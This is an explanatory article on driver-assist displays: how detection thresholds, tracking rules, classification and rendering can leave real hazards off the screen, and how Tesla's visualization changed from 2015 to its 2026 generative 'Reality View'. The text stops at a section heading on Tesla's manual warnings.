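# Driver-assist displays and the hazards they do not show

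## What a driver-assist display shows

A driver on a highway, with the car steering itself and holding its speed, has two views of the traffic. Through the windshield, the driver sees a gray hatchback ahead, a delivery truck in the lane to the right, and white lane lines. A screen behind the steering wheel or in the middle of the dashboard shows a drawing of the same scene, with a simple model of a car ahead, a boxier model for the truck, lines for the lanes, and the driver's own car near the bottom. The hatchback's model moves up the screen when the hatchback pulls away, and the truck's model slides down and off the edge when the truck drops back.

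A driver-assist display is the screen area on which a car draws the road users, lanes and objects it has detected. It draws them using stock models. In 2020 the trade news site Teslarati noted that Tesla's display had only generic sedans and SUVs, so a Ford Escape in the next lane would not look like a Ford Escape.

A driver-assist display can draw a bicycle lying in the driveway only after its software has detected it, whereas a backup camera shows an actual picture of the area behind the car, in which the bicycle appears whether or not any software has recognized it. In a driver-assist system, several processing steps lie between the sensors and the screen, and an object can be lost at any of them.

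In *Car Status*, a page of the Model Y owner's manual, Tesla describes the drawing on the car's touchscreen as "a real-time visualization of the road as detected by" the car's own components. It warns that "some vehicles may not be displayed" and tells drivers never to rely on the touchscreen to decide whether a vehicle is present, for instance in the blind spot. *Instrument Panel*, the equivalent page for an older Model S layout, carries the same warning.

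The display shows what the software has detected, but it cannot by itself show what the software has missed, because that would require a second detector that had found those objects. The car can warn the driver about some general sensor problems. Teslas, for example, show a message when something blocks or dazzles a camera. But if every camera is working and the software still fails to detect a particular truck, there is no message to show.

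### The systems behind the drawing

The display usually accompanies a handful of driver-assistance functions, and the same detections matter to them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, defines the main ones in *Driver Assistance Technologies*:

- Adaptive cruise control adjusts the car's speed to keep a set distance from the lead vehicle, meaning the vehicle ahead in the same lane.
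- Lane centering steers continuously to keep the car near the middle of its lane.
- Forward collision warning alerts the driver that the car is about to hit something ahead. It does not brake.
- Automatic emergency braking applies the brakes by itself when it judges a forward collision imminent, or adds braking force if the driver has pressed the pedal too gently.

The names of driver-assist functions on the dashboard vary a good deal. The National Academies' *Evaluating and Delivering Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS) Education* (2025) lists a dozen names for adaptive cruise control alone. Tesla calls its version Traffic-Aware Cruise Control and its lane-centering function Autosteer.

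SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from Level 0 (the driver does everything) to Level 5 (the car drives itself everywhere). A Level 2 system steers and controls speed at the same time, but the driver must watch the road and stay ready to act. Adaptive cruise control alone is Level 1. Tesla's Autopilot, which combines Traffic-Aware Cruise Control with Autosteer, is Level 2.

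*Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes Tesla's cruise control. The system holds the speed the driver has set, brakes to keep its distance behind a slower vehicle, and accelerates back to the set speed once the area ahead is no longer obstructed. In practice, this has to mean that the system detects no obstruction. If the system stops detecting a lead vehicle, it can therefore stop slowing the car for that vehicle at the same moment the vehicle disappears from the screen. Tesla also cautions in *Self-Driving Limitations and Warnings* that Traffic-Aware Cruise Control is for comfort and convenience and "is not a collision warning or avoidance system".

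Each system also has an operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and traffic the maker designed it for. Tesla designed Autosteer for highways with a center divider, clear lane markings and no cross-traffic. A maker can enforce such limits in software or just print them in the manual. In the manual for the 2015 Model S that the NTSB examined, Tesla told drivers to use Autosteer only on highways and limited-access roads (roads that traffic joins and leaves by ramps), but it did not use software to restrict Autosteer by type of road. The NTSB added that the driving public may not understand the limits of partial automation, although designers do.

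NHTSA describes the driver's job at Level 2 as "You Drive, You Monitor", meaning that the driver remains responsible for driving even while the car steers and brakes. The driver has to watch the road, check the mirrors, and brake or steer without waiting for an alert. Tesla also requires hands on the wheel, while Cadillac's Super Cruise instead uses a camera to check that the driver is looking forward. In both systems, the driver is supposed to catch whatever the car does not detect, so the driver matters most for objects missing from the display.

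### Four combinations of road and screen

An object is either there or not, and the display either draws it or does not. That gives four cases.

| | The display draws an object | The display draws nothing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **An object is there** | Correct drawing: a car ahead on a straight highway appears as a car ahead | Omission: the car ahead goes over the crest of a hill and its model vanishes |
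| **Nothing is there** | Phantom: the display puts a pedestrian on an empty sidewalk | Clear road: an empty lane appears as an empty lane |

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, describes an ordinary case of a hazard the display does not show in *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019). When a lead vehicle crests a hill, the radar loses it and the display stops drawing it, even though the vehicle is still there and may be braking on the far side.

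The screen is identical in the two cases in the right-hand column, although one has a car beyond the crest and the other has only road. The 2017 Mercedes-Benz E-Class that IIHS used in its research has a single icon, a small car that is green when the system detects a lead vehicle and gray when it does not. The icon is therefore gray both when the lane is empty and when it contains a car the system has not detected. An empty patch of road on a more detailed display has the same two possible meanings.

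Some omissions are easier for a driver to notice than others. When the model of a lead vehicle disappears from the screen at a hilltop, the driver can see the change. But if the software never detects a truck pulling out of a side road, the screen keeps showing an empty lane.

A little arithmetic shows what an empty patch of screen is worth. Suppose that the chance of a vehicle on some stretch of road is *p*, and that the display omits a share *m* of the vehicles that are really there. Leaving phantoms aside, the chance that a vehicle is present when the display draws none is

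*pm* / (*pm* + 1 − *p*).

If, to use invented figures, the chance that a vehicle is there is 1 in 1,000 and the software omits 1 vehicle in 20, an empty screen lowers the chance to about 1 in 20,000. But if the vehicle is of a kind, or at an angle, that the software always misses, *m* is 1 and the formula returns *p*. The chance is still 1 in 1,000, and the driver has learned nothing from the screen. The screen looks the same in both cases and doesn't show the value of *m*. Tesla warns that some vehicles may not appear but gives no rate. Drivers probably judge the rate from everyday traffic, mostly the backs of cars going the same way, and their estimate may be badly wrong for anything unusual.

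A phantom is easier to catch than an omission because it gives the driver a particular place to check. If the display draws a pedestrian on the right, the driver can look to the right and see that nobody is there. A truck missing from the display is also plainly visible through the windshield, but nothing on the screen prompts the driver to look for it. The driver has to see the truck on the road first and then notice that the display doesn't show it.

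False detections can still be harmful. Tesla warns that its cruise control sometimes slows the car unnecessarily because the system has responded to something in another lane or to something that is not there. This can startle the driver and anyone following behind, but the slowing also lets the driver notice the mistake.

### Detected, drawn and acted on

The four cases cover only whether what is on the screen matches what is on the road, not what the car does. Detecting an object, drawing it and acting on it are separate events. Two other situations are easy to confuse with an omission.

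A display can draw an object that the car does not act on, so a drawn object is good evidence that the software has detected something but much weaker evidence that the car will slow down. Often no action is needed, as with a parked car across the street. *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, the manual page for Tesla's package for city streets and highways, describes a display that highlights the objects the system is "actively controlling for" and leaves the rest as background. In other cases the car may fail to act when it should. With Tesla's Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control switched on, the display draws upcoming lights and stop signs, but Tesla cautions that the feature "may not stop for all traffic controls". Tesla's cruise control may also fail to brake for a vehicle that is only partly in the lane, especially above 80 km/h, even though a display could draw that vehicle.

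The reverse also happens when the car acts on an object that the display does not draw. Tesla notes that while Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is engaged, the system uses camera data that the drawing may not represent. Strictly, such an object is an omission too, but the software has detected it and the car may already be braking for it. The driver feels the car slow for no reason shown on the screen, and has to look through the windshield to tell whether it is reacting to something real.

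An empty screen, then, does not prove that the car failed to detect an object. A car's stored data may include what the software detected. If investigators have only that record after a crash, they must infer what the screen showed, and they cannot determine from the record or the inference whether the driver was looking at it.

### What the display is for

The most basic use of a driver-assist display is to show system status. IIHS says displays are important because they show drivers how the system is responding to a situation, or that it is temporarily inactive. A display can also build trust, since a driver who repeatedly sees cars on the screen where they are on the road has some reason to believe that the system detects traffic. Drivers can also learn the system's limits from the display. Lane lines disappear from the screen when the cameras can no longer detect the paint, so an attentive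 driver learns where the steering assistance is likely to stop working.

The displays serve all of these purposes tolerably well when the car detects what is around it, or when it loses something it had been drawing. The central question is which purposes, if any, they still serve when the car never detects a hazard. On a Tesla, the blue steering-wheel icon correctly stays blue, because Autosteer is still steering. The lane lines and neighboring cars may also be accurate. Because nothing on the screen has changed, the driver has no reason to trust the system less and does not learn about its limits.

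On May 7, 2016, near Williston, Florida, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot drove under a semitrailer that was turning across its path, killing the driver. The NTSB found no record that the car's systems had identified the truck. In March 2019, according to IIHS, a Tesla Model 3 on Autopilot went under the side of a tractor-trailer in Delray Beach, Florida, and its driver also died.

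## How sensor data become a picture of the road

Suppose a street sweeper is moving slowly in the lane ahead, 80 meters away and in plain view of the car's cameras. Before the driver-assist display can show it, the software has to pick it out of the sensor data, score how likely it is to be a real object, compare that score with a threshold, and link it to detections from other moments. The software then has to assign it a class, select it for the screen, and place a stored 3D model there. It can lose the sweeper at any of these steps. A street sweeper is harder for the software to handle than a hatchback because sweepers are uncommon in traffic and so, most likely, in the recordings engineers use to train the software.

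Carmakers rarely publish their rules for these steps, but researchers and open-source developers do. Their numbers give a rough idea of the scale, although a car on sale may use quite different ones.

### From sensor to scored detection

A camera turns incoming light into a grid of pixels. Radar and lidar (a laser range sensor) turn reflected radio waves or laser pulses into points at measured distances. Even at this first step, a real object may leave no usable trace because another vehicle hides it, low sun washes out the image, or it is so far away that it fills only a few pixels. Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, show a distant car that their lidar-based detector lost for three consecutive timesteps and then found again. They think the likely causes were the distance and the way black objects absorb laser light.

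If the sensors do pick up the sweeper, the next step is detection, in which the software uses one moment's sensor data to estimate whether and where an object is present. In the common method that Motro and Ghosh describe, the software covers the scene with many overlapping candidate regions, and a trained classifier gives each one a confidence score for how likely it is to contain an object. Several regions usually cover the same sweeper, so the software keeps the highest-scoring one and discards the others that overlap it. It outputs the remaining regions as a short list of boxes, each with its score.

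The classifier may give the sweeper a low score because little in its training data looked like one. If a motorcycle just in front of the sweeper overlaps it in the camera image, the software may also discard one of the two as a duplicate. Steps that speed up detection can discard regions that contain vehicles. In a lightweight lidar detector that Motro and Ghosh built, a quick first pass removed 99.8% of the regions without a vehicle, but also 14% of the regions with one. Since several regions cover each vehicle, the detector can lose one region and still find the vehicle, but it has fewer chances to do so.

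An object can also come out of this step distorted. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) sorts perception errors into missed objects, false objects, wrong classes and wrong measurements. A wrong measurement might cause the display to draw the sweeper in the next lane, where there is no sweeper, and leave it out of the lane it is actually in.

### Setting the threshold

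A display has to either draw a model or leave the space empty, so the software compares each confidence score with a threshold and drops everything below it. The table uses invented scores to show what happens as the threshold falls.

| On the road | Score | Threshold 0.6 | Threshold 0.4 | Threshold 0.25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hatchback | 0.95 | Drawn | Drawn | Drawn |
| Street sweeper | 0.45 | Omission | Drawn | Drawn |
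| Shadow under a bridge | 0.35 | Nothing drawn | Nothing drawn | Phantom |
| Half-hidden motorcycle | 0.30 | Omission | Omission | Drawn |

Lowering the threshold gives fewer omissions and more phantoms. In this example, no threshold displays all three vehicles without also displaying the shadow, because the shadow scores higher than the motorcycle. Only a better detector or better sensor data could give the motorcycle the higher score.

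The share of vehicles that a display omits, *m* in the formula for an empty screen, therefore depends partly on where the maker sets the threshold. It also depends on what counts as a correct detection, so a published accuracy figure means little without both settings. In their main test, Motro and Ghosh counted an estimated box as a match if it overlapped the true one by more than 30%, and in a stricter test they required 70%.

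Developers probably hear more about false detections than about missed objects. *Failing to Learn* (2017), a paper on finding perception failures automatically, points out that test drivers easily notice false detections because the vehicle often stops or swerves for them. When the system misses an object, test drivers usually have nothing to report unless the car needed to react to it. Yet with the best detectors of that time, misses far outnumbered false detections. A team that tuned its threshold by complaints alone would tend to set it too high.

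### Why the software waits for repeated detections

If the display drew every detection above the threshold as it came in, the picture would flicker. The sweeper's model might blink on and off as its score hovered around the threshold, and phantoms would appear briefly. A drone's software might run object detection on about 30 camera frames a second (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026, *Principles of Robot Autonomy*). At that rate, a false detection in one frame in a thousand would put a phantom on the screen roughly every half minute.

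The usual remedy is to link detections over time. A track is a series of detections that the software treats as one object with a position and speed. For each new frame, the software predicts where every tracked object should be and matches the new detections to those predictions. MathWorks' *multiobjecttracker system object* describes a multi-object tracker in which a detection that matches no existing track starts a new one, which stays tentative until enough further detections join it. The software can lose the sweeper during matching if it assigns the sweeper's detections to the track of a van alongside.

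Published rules for confirming a track differ in detail:

- The settings in Autoware Foundation's *autoware multi object tracker*, part of an open-source driving system, call for three measurements before the software counts a pedestrian or bicycle track as confident. By default it does not publish tentative objects to the rest of the system.
- *Event-RGB Adaptive Tracking for Nighttime Highway Perception* (2026) requires at least five matched detections and a track at least half a second old. A car at 100 km/h covers about 14 meters in that time.
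- *Constrained Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cognitive Radar Resource Management* (2026) uses a radar rule of three detections in four scans. Two hits, a miss and a hit start a track, but after two hits and two misses the software clears its record and the earlier hits no longer count.

Some arithmetic shows how such a rule sorts objects. As an illustration, take a rule that an object must be detected in at least 4 of 5 frames, and let *p* be the chance of detecting it in any one frame. If the frames are independent, the chance of confirmation is

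5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵.

The first term covers the five ways of missing exactly one frame, and the second covers missing none. An ordinary car that the software detects in 95% of frames has about a 98% chance of being confirmed, while a street sweeper detected in 50% of frames has about a 19% chance. A false detection that appears in 10% of frames is confirmed only about once in 2,200 tries. The rule is therefore very good at removing flicker, but it also removes real objects that the software detects inconsistently.

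If the frames were independent, the sweeper's 19% chance of passing each five-frame test would not matter much, because the display would usually just draw it a little late. Five frames take a sixth of a second at 30 frames a second, so there would be twelve separate tests in two seconds, and the sweeper would pass at least one of them more than 90% of the time.

But a detector that misses an object in one frame tends to miss it in the next. Motro and Ghosh argue that the chance of detecting an object depends mainly on lasting features of the object and its surroundings, and a street sweeper has the same shape and the same light on it a thirtieth of a second later. In the extreme case, the software would detect half of all street sweepers in every frame and the other half in none. The average would still be 50% per frame, but more frames would not help the software detect the second half.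 An unusual object can therefore stay off the screen for seconds. A car closing on the sweeper at 25 meters per second covers 80 meters in just over three seconds.

The same correlation affects whether the software should keep a track. Motro and Ghosh consider the distant car that went undetected for three timesteps. They start with a 0.999 probability that the car exists. If misses are independent and each has a 5% chance, three in a row are so unlikely for a real object that the probability falls to about 0.11, and a tracker would have good reason to drop the car. If misses come in runs, three in a row are weaker evidence that the car isn't there, and the probability falls only to 0.875.

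False detections can also persist. In one recording, a bicycle, a signpost and some barrier poles beside the road together looked like a vehicle for several frames. The detector's score was only about 0.15 each time. Motro and Ghosh calculate that a tracker which treats four such detections as independent evidence could reach 99.8% confidence in a vehicle that was not there. Requiring repeated detections therefore works well against random false detections but poorly against those with a stable cause.

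In a test on ten recorded scenes with 281 vehicles, modifying a tracker to allow for persistent false detections raised a standard tracking score by about 5 to 14 points, depending on the detector. Allowing for persistent misses raised it by only 0.2 to 1.3 points. The smaller gain is expected, because a tracker can follow a known object through a gap in detections but cannot follow one the detector never found.

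Most trackers keep a known object for a short time after they stop detecting it. The nighttime highway tracker keeps a confirmed track for half a second without a new detection and a tentative one for only 0.2 seconds. The Autoware Foundation's *autoware radar object tracker* has a lifetime setting of one second. If a display draws such tracks, an object on the screen may briefly be a prediction with no current detection behind it. This helps when a car passes briefly behind a truck, but the tracker soon drops an object it no longer detects. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) uses a scenario in which the tracker drops a stopped car ahead after nine consecutive missed detections, and five more misses lead to a crash.

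*Probabilistic 3D Multi-Modal, Multi-Object Tracking for Autonomous Driving* (2020) replaces the waiting period with a trained classifier that scores each unmatched detection and starts a track at once if the score exceeds 0.5. However, the result then depends on another threshold and another set of training data.

Using several sensors can help or hurt, depending on how the software combines them. Sensor fusion means combining data from cameras, radar or other sensors into one judgement about an object. The tracker in *Multi-Object Tracking with Camera-LiDAR Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2024) starts a new track only from a joint camera and lidar measurement, because the lidar gives an accurate position and the camera gives the class. If two sensors each independently detected 90% of objects, accepting a detection from either would catch 99% of objects, while requiring both would catch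 81%. The stricter rule accepts fewer false detections, but the tracker can't start a track for an object that one sensor fails to detect.

### Objects that fit no class

Classification uses the sensor data for an object to assign it a label, such as car, bus or pedestrian. It often happens together with detection, and the display needs the label to pick which model to show. Most systems choose the label from a fixed list. *All Tesla FSD Visualizations and What They Mean* (Cristovao, 2022), a guide on a Tesla fan site, lists seven types of vehicle that Tesla's display can show, and street sweepers are not among them.

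If a detector's list of classes does not include street sweepers, it may label one as a small truck. This error does little harm, because the driver still sees a large vehicle in the right place. It is worse if the sweeper scores low for every class on the list, because it then falls below the threshold and does not appear on the screen. A vehicle detector is already classifying when it scores a region, so a gap in the list can affect whether the software detects an object as well as how it labels it.

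Assumptions about size can cause similar problems. Motro and Ghosh tested their lightweight detector on KITTI, a public set of traffic recordings whose vehicle class leaves out large vehicles. The detector could therefore treat every vehicle as 4 meters long and 1.7 meters high, which is reasonable for that test but wrong for a tractor-trailer.

Tracking rules can put unfamiliar objects at a further disadvantage. The MathWorks tracker can confirm a track immediately if the detection comes with a known class, but an unclassified object must be detected repeatedly first. This is sensible because a recognizable car is less likely to be noise than a shapeless blob, but the display would therefore draw common objects sooner than unusual ones.

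Occupancy methods address part of this problem. They divide the space around the car into small cubes, called voxels, and estimate whether something fills each one. A street sweeper, a fallen mattress or an overturned trailer becomes a block of filled voxels about the size of the object. The car can steer around that block even if the software has not identified the object.

The method still depends on what the sensors pick up and what the model learned in training. A camera does not measure distance directly, so a camera-based model has to estimate which voxels an object fills from its appearance, using what it learned from a limited set of scenes. *LOC* (2025), a paper on recognizing objects outside the training categories, shows a model labeling some voxels of an object absent from its training data as a known category or as free space. Labeling voxels as free space again leaves that part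 of the object out of the picture, and changing the list of names on the screen would not fix this.

Researchers have also tried to make occupancy models flag unfamiliar objects. In *Out-of-Distribution Semantic Occupancy Prediction*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) warn that existing methods focus on scenes like those in their training data, which raises the risk of undetected anomalies. Their own method was far from dependable at separating unfamiliar voxels from familiar ones, scoring 65.5% on a measure where random guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. This score does not measure how often the model omits objects, because a model can fail to recognize an object as unfamiliar and still mark the space as filled.

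*ProOOD* (2026) links the difficulty to training data in which common objects such as cars dominate and rare ones appear only a few times. Models trained on such data can be overconfident in their predictions. The paper says that current models still lack a principled way to handle rare classes and uncertainty about individual voxels together. Occupancy methods probably reduce the number of objects that disappear because the system has no name for them, but nothing in this research suggests that they eliminate such cases.

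### From a track to a drawing

By this stage the software has a list of confirmed tracks, each with a position, speed, size and perhaps a class, but it does not have to draw them all. A designer might leave out distant vehicles, parked cars or objects behind a barrier to keep the screen readable. A patent application with a 2009 priority date, listed by the European Patent Office as *Procédé pour la représentation d'objets présents dans le champ environnant d'un véhicule* (a method for displaying objects around a vehicle), describes a selection step that applies one or more criteria to objects after the system recognizes them. The application is not evidence that any car uses this step.

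Tesla's manual warns about camera data missing from the drawing, which would fit a selection step of this kind. Cristovao writes that the drawings do not correspond one-to-one with what the car can detect, and that in 2022 the software could already detect emergency vehicles but the display did not yet draw them as emergency vehicles. His account is based on watching the screen and on details that people found in Tesla's software, so it is evidence from outsiders about how the selection works.

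In the last step, the software draws the selected tracks as an image. For each track, it looks up a stored 3D model for the object's class, places it at the estimated position and turns it to the estimated heading. It may also stretch or shrink the model. Tesla's software began doing this in 2022, when a short bus started to appear as a shortened copy of the full-length one. An object can still be left out of the image at this step if the designers stored no model for its class and provided no generic shape to use instead.

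The drawing also leaves out the confidence score. The wheels and windows come from a stock model stored in the car's memory, so a truck that barely passed the threshold can look as solid to the driver as one that passed it easily. A designer could fade or blur uncertain objects to show the difference.

### How the picture can part from the driving

In a traditional design, separate programs handle perception (finding what is around the car), prediction (estimating where it will go) and planning (choosing a path and speed). Perception passes a list of objects to the planner, and the display can draw from the same list. If it does, an object missing from the screen is usually missing from the planner's list too. But the designers may filter the display separately, for example by requiring more detections to show an object than to brake for it. The car could then start slowing for a street sweeper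 before the sweeper appears on the screen.

This design loses information each time one program passes its results to the next. *PARA-Drive* (Weng, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2024), a study from the chipmaker NVIDIA's research group, identifies thresholds and filters between the programs as one cause. If the threshold removes a motorcycle with a score of 0.30, the planner receives no information that a motorcycle might be there. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) adds that errors compound from one program to the next.

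An end-to-end system avoids that loss. Engineers train one neural network to take in sensor data and output either a path or steering and speed commands. The network doesn't have to produce a list of objects, so faint evidence of the motorcycle can still affect the steering. But the display still needs objects to draw. In research systems, these usually come from a side output, an extra part of the network that engineers train to report vehicles, lanes or occupied space.

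Side outputs also help with the training. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026), a review of such systems, gives the basic formula:

*L* = *L*(perception) + *β* × *L*(planning).

Here *L* is the total error that training tries to reduce, and *β* sets how heavily planning errors count relative to perception errors. The network has to get reasonably good at both locating objects and driving, but the formula does not require the two outputs to agree at any given moment. A network can have a low total error and still leave the sweeper out of its object list while planning a path around it, or list the sweeper and plan a path that ignores it.

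Weng and colleagues tested a design in which the planner and the perception parts all read the same internal map of features around the car, but the planner does not read the perception parts' output. After training, engineers can switch off the perception parts or run them less often, using them only when they want them for explanation, safety checks or what the paper calls "user display". With those parts off, the system ran 2.77 times as fast as an earlier design.

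Training on the perception tasks still improved the planning, even though the planner never received the finished list of objects. Without the occupancy task, the average collision rate of the planned paths rose from 0.20% to 0.64%, and without the task of predicting other road users' motion it rose to 0.60%. The researchers compared planned paths with recorded drives and did not let the system drive, so these figures do not measure how often a car would crash.

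In a car built this way, the display and the planner would use much of the same information, but neither would determine the other's output. If the shared features contain no trace of the sweeper, the display will probably omit it and the planner will probably fail to respond to it. If the features do contain a trace of it, the display or the planner can still miss it when the other does not.

Some end-to-end designs connect the two more closely. Weng and colleagues describe an earlier system, OccNet, whose planner relies on the final outputs of its perception parts. *Perception in Plan* (2025) builds perception into planning, and at each step the network analyzes the regions around its candidate paths. A picture drawn from that system would reflect the driving decision more closely, but it might leave out things away from those paths.

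Tesla has said the most in public about an end-to-end system in customers' cars. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads its AI team, described the system at a research workshop in October 2025. According to a third-party transcript of the talk, *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025), he said the network driving the car no longer does "explicit perception" of things like vehicles and road boundaries. Engineers can prompt the same model to predict occupied space, objects, traffic lights and road edges, he said, but in the car only the control actions matter and "everything else is auxiliary". He also said the older interface between perception and planning lost information. He gave much the same account in *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (June 2026), describing vehicle detection and road boundaries as extra outputs that help engineers debug the system.

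Neither talk explains where the display gets its data. The data may come from the side outputs that Elluswamy described, which would fit both talks and the warning in the manual. They may also come from a separate perception network that Tesla kept from its older software, or from both. These are all outsiders' inferences.

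## What Tesla and other makers draw, and what they leave out

In its early years, Tesla's display drew lane lines and a few vehicles. By 2022 it was drawing dogs, trash cans and speed bumps, and in November 2026 Tesla began replacing the drawing with AI-generated video. The 2017 Mercedes-Benz E-Class shows only one small car, either green or gray. These designs differ in how much they show and in what a driver would see if the software missed something.

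### Tesla's display from 2015 to 2022

The drawing appeared on the instrument panel behind the steering wheel in the Model S of 2015 and 2016. Cristovao wrote in 2022 that Tesla at first showed only road markings and some vehicles.

According to CleanTechnica's *Tesla Improves Visibility & Safety With Autopilot’s New Full 360 Degree View*, version 9.0 of Tesla's in-car software, released in 2018, used the side cameras to add vehicles beside and behind the car to the display. It also gave tractor-trailers, large SUVs and motorcycles recognizable shapes. In the previous version, a motorcycle had looked like a car that glitched in and out of the screen. The earlier panel therefore seems to have left out most traffic beside and behind the car, so drivers could not tell from an empty space there whether the road was clear.

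Tesla later added traffic cones to its display. According to release notes quoted by the trade site Electrek, the car would now also suggest or attempt a lane change if it detected a cone while Navigate on Autopilot was engaged. That feature follows a highway route and changes lanes.

The next large expansion came with version 9 of the Full Self-Driving beta, a test release that Tesla began shipping to selected owners on July 10, 2021. Its numbering is unrelated to that of the 2018 software. Nedelea (2021), in *Check Out Tesla FSD V9 And Its New ‘Mind Of Car’ Feature*, quotes release notes promising "an expanded visualization to show additional surrounding information" whenever Full Self-Driving was engaged. Switching the feature on or off could therefore add or remove objects on the screen. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, called the new view "mind of car", a name that could easily lead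 owners to think it showed everything the software had detected.

By September 2022, Cristovao's list of drawn objects included walking pedestrians, bicycles, dogs, trash cans, poles, speed bumps, crosswalks and stop signs. He was still hoping for gates, buildings, walls, trees, and trailers other than the tractor-trailers already on the list. He thought trailers might be harder to add because there are so many types and people can see through parts of them.

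Tesla's display showed some objects as the nearest thing Tesla had a model for. It showed construction barrels, and occasionally mailboxes, as traffic cones, and it drew every traffic light with three lamps regardless of how many the real one had.

The display also became more detailed in ways that had little to do with detection. Beta 10.12 gave sedans wheels, windows and a glass roof, where the older graphic had looked like a Tesla key fob. The windows were new artwork and did not require the car to detect more vehicles.

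Changes to detection were harder to notice from the driver's seat. Tesmanian's *Tesla FSD Beta 10.69.2 Wide Rollout Has Begun* reproduces release notes in which Tesla reported eliminating 26% of missed detections for distant crossing vehicles. Tesla didn't give the original miss rate. If the software had been missing 20 of every 100 such vehicles, it would now miss about 15. A driver would notice the new windows on the first trip but would have to keep track of missed vehicles over many trips to notice the improvement in detection.

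### Objects the software cannot name

In the same release, according to Cristovao, Tesla's display began drawing objects that the software could not identify. It showed them as a pile of debris, whatever their real shape.

The release date is reasonably firm. Tesla North published *Tesla FSD Beta v10.69 Release Notes* (2022) on August 20, the night Tesla released the first 10.69 version. Tesmanian describes a staged rollout to 1,000 drivers, then another 10,000, and finally, with 10.69.2, all of the roughly 100,000 people in the beta program. Cristovao's guide covered 10.69.2 by September 21.

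The evidence for the debris pile is weaker. It does not appear in the 10.69.2 release notes that Tesmanian reproduces, so the claim rests on the fan site and its screenshot. According to the notes, Tesla's occupancy network now let the car respond to "arbitrary low-speed moving volumes", including shapes that a simple box fits badly. The display needs some way to show objects that the car can respond to but cannot classify, and a debris pile could serve that purpose, but the notes describe only how the car drives.

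A generic shape helps when the software has found an object but has no label for it. The street sweeper that scores low as a truck, a bus and a car could then appear as debris in the lane instead of being left off the display. The driver would know where to look, although a heap of debris may suggest something smaller than a sweeper. A generic shape doesn't help when an object is entirely missing from the software's output, because the display has no position for drawing it.

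Tesla's display also did not always use the generic shape for unfamiliar objects. Futurism's *Video Shows Tesla Self-Driving System Mistaking Train for Procession* (2025) describes a clip filmed by a Model Y driver waiting at a railroad crossing. The display drew the passing train first as semi-trailers and then as a line of extremely long cars, which flickered in and out and sometimes appeared off the track. The software appears to have assigned the train to the closest class on its list and then stretched a stock model to fit the measured length.

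Futurism adds that similar reports go back at least to 2022. The clip shows only the screen, so we can't tell from it whether the car would have stopped for the train. Still, the stretched cars on the display were probably more useful than an empty crossing, because they were large and in roughly the right place, except when they briefly flickered out.

### Generated video in late 2026

On November 21, 2026, Tesla began sending version 15 of Full Self-Driving (Supervised) to owners in its early-access program. The release notes, which appear in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), introduce Reality View, a "real-time generative driving visualization" from a virtual camera above the car. In another entry, Tesla says it replaced "all of the explicit model signals" behind the display with a single end-to-end visualization.

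Musk expected a wide release in December. The feature needs Tesla's newer AI4 (Hardware 4) computer, so in late November most Teslas still had the drawn display. Tesla had kept adjusting that display during the year. *Version 2026.27.6*, a release note reproduced by the Tesla data service Tessie, describes a setting that lets drivers choose how far the drawing zooms in.

Musk explained how Reality View works in a series of posts. The Serbian news site Kurir and the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber summarize them in *Tesla napravila do sada neviđeno u automobilima* and *Tesla, otomobillerinde 1 milyar parametreli yapay zeka modeli çalıştırıyor*:

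1. A vision encoder, a network that turns camera images into a compact set of features, runs 18 times a second.
2. It passes those features to two separate networks. One, with about 3 billion parameters (the numbers a network learns in training), makes the driving decisions. The other, with about 1 billion, makes the picture.
3. The picture network is a diffusion model. It adds random noise to the previous picture and then removes the noise in steps, using the latest camera features as a guide.
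4. The result is video at 36 frames a second, in batches of eight frames.

As described, the picture doesn't require a list of tracked objects or a library of stock models, so it can contain things that Tesla never made a model for. The reviewer in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15* (2026) was impressed by the grass, trees and buildings, and wrote that at first they found it hard to believe no drone was following the car. They could tell from the road signs that the picture was AI-generated.

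An omission would probably look different too. When the older display misses a truck, it shows plain gray road in the truck's place. A diffusion model has to fill every pixel, so if the camera features contain no trace of the truck, it would most likely draw ordinary asphalt with realistic texture and shadows. This is an inference from how such models work. Tesla's release notes give no figure for how often Reality View leaves out a real object or invents one.

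People are already confused about how the picture relates to the driving. Kurir concludes that the screen now shows how the car perceives its surroundings. DonanımHaber concludes the opposite from the same posts, saying that the picture comes from a separate network from the one that drives, so the car may have detected an object that is missing from the screen. An object should also be able to appear on the screen without affecting the driving network, which matters more for safety.

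DonanımHaber's interpretation fits the design better. The display and the driving network use the same features, as in the system that Weng and colleagues tested, but the picture is not a readout of what the driving network has taken into account.

Jalopnik's *Tesla Wants You To Watch Its 'Reality View' Instead Of Paying Attention* (2026) reports that even Tesla owners admit they are confused about which objects the car does and doesn't see. The article quotes a post by someone delighted that version 15 "can see chain link fence and power lines". Since a fence appeared on the display, the encoder may well have picked up something fence-like, but the picture doesn't show whether the car would steer around the fence.

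The video also lags by around one second, according to TechRadar's *Tesla drivers hail new 'Reality Mode' update*. A driver looking at the screen would see a truck pull out about a second later than one looking through the windshield. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 28 meters in that time. Musk has said that Tesla can cut the delay by roughly 35%, which would reduce that distance to about 18 meters.

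In TechRadar's view, the main aim of Reality View is to give drivers confidence that the car is "seeing" the world correctly. A convincing picture will probably do that whether or not the confidence is justified. The lines and arrows drawn on top may be more informative, since they show the car's planned movements. If a blue line runs through where a real truck is standing, an attentive driver has a reason to brake.

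### What Tesla's manuals warn

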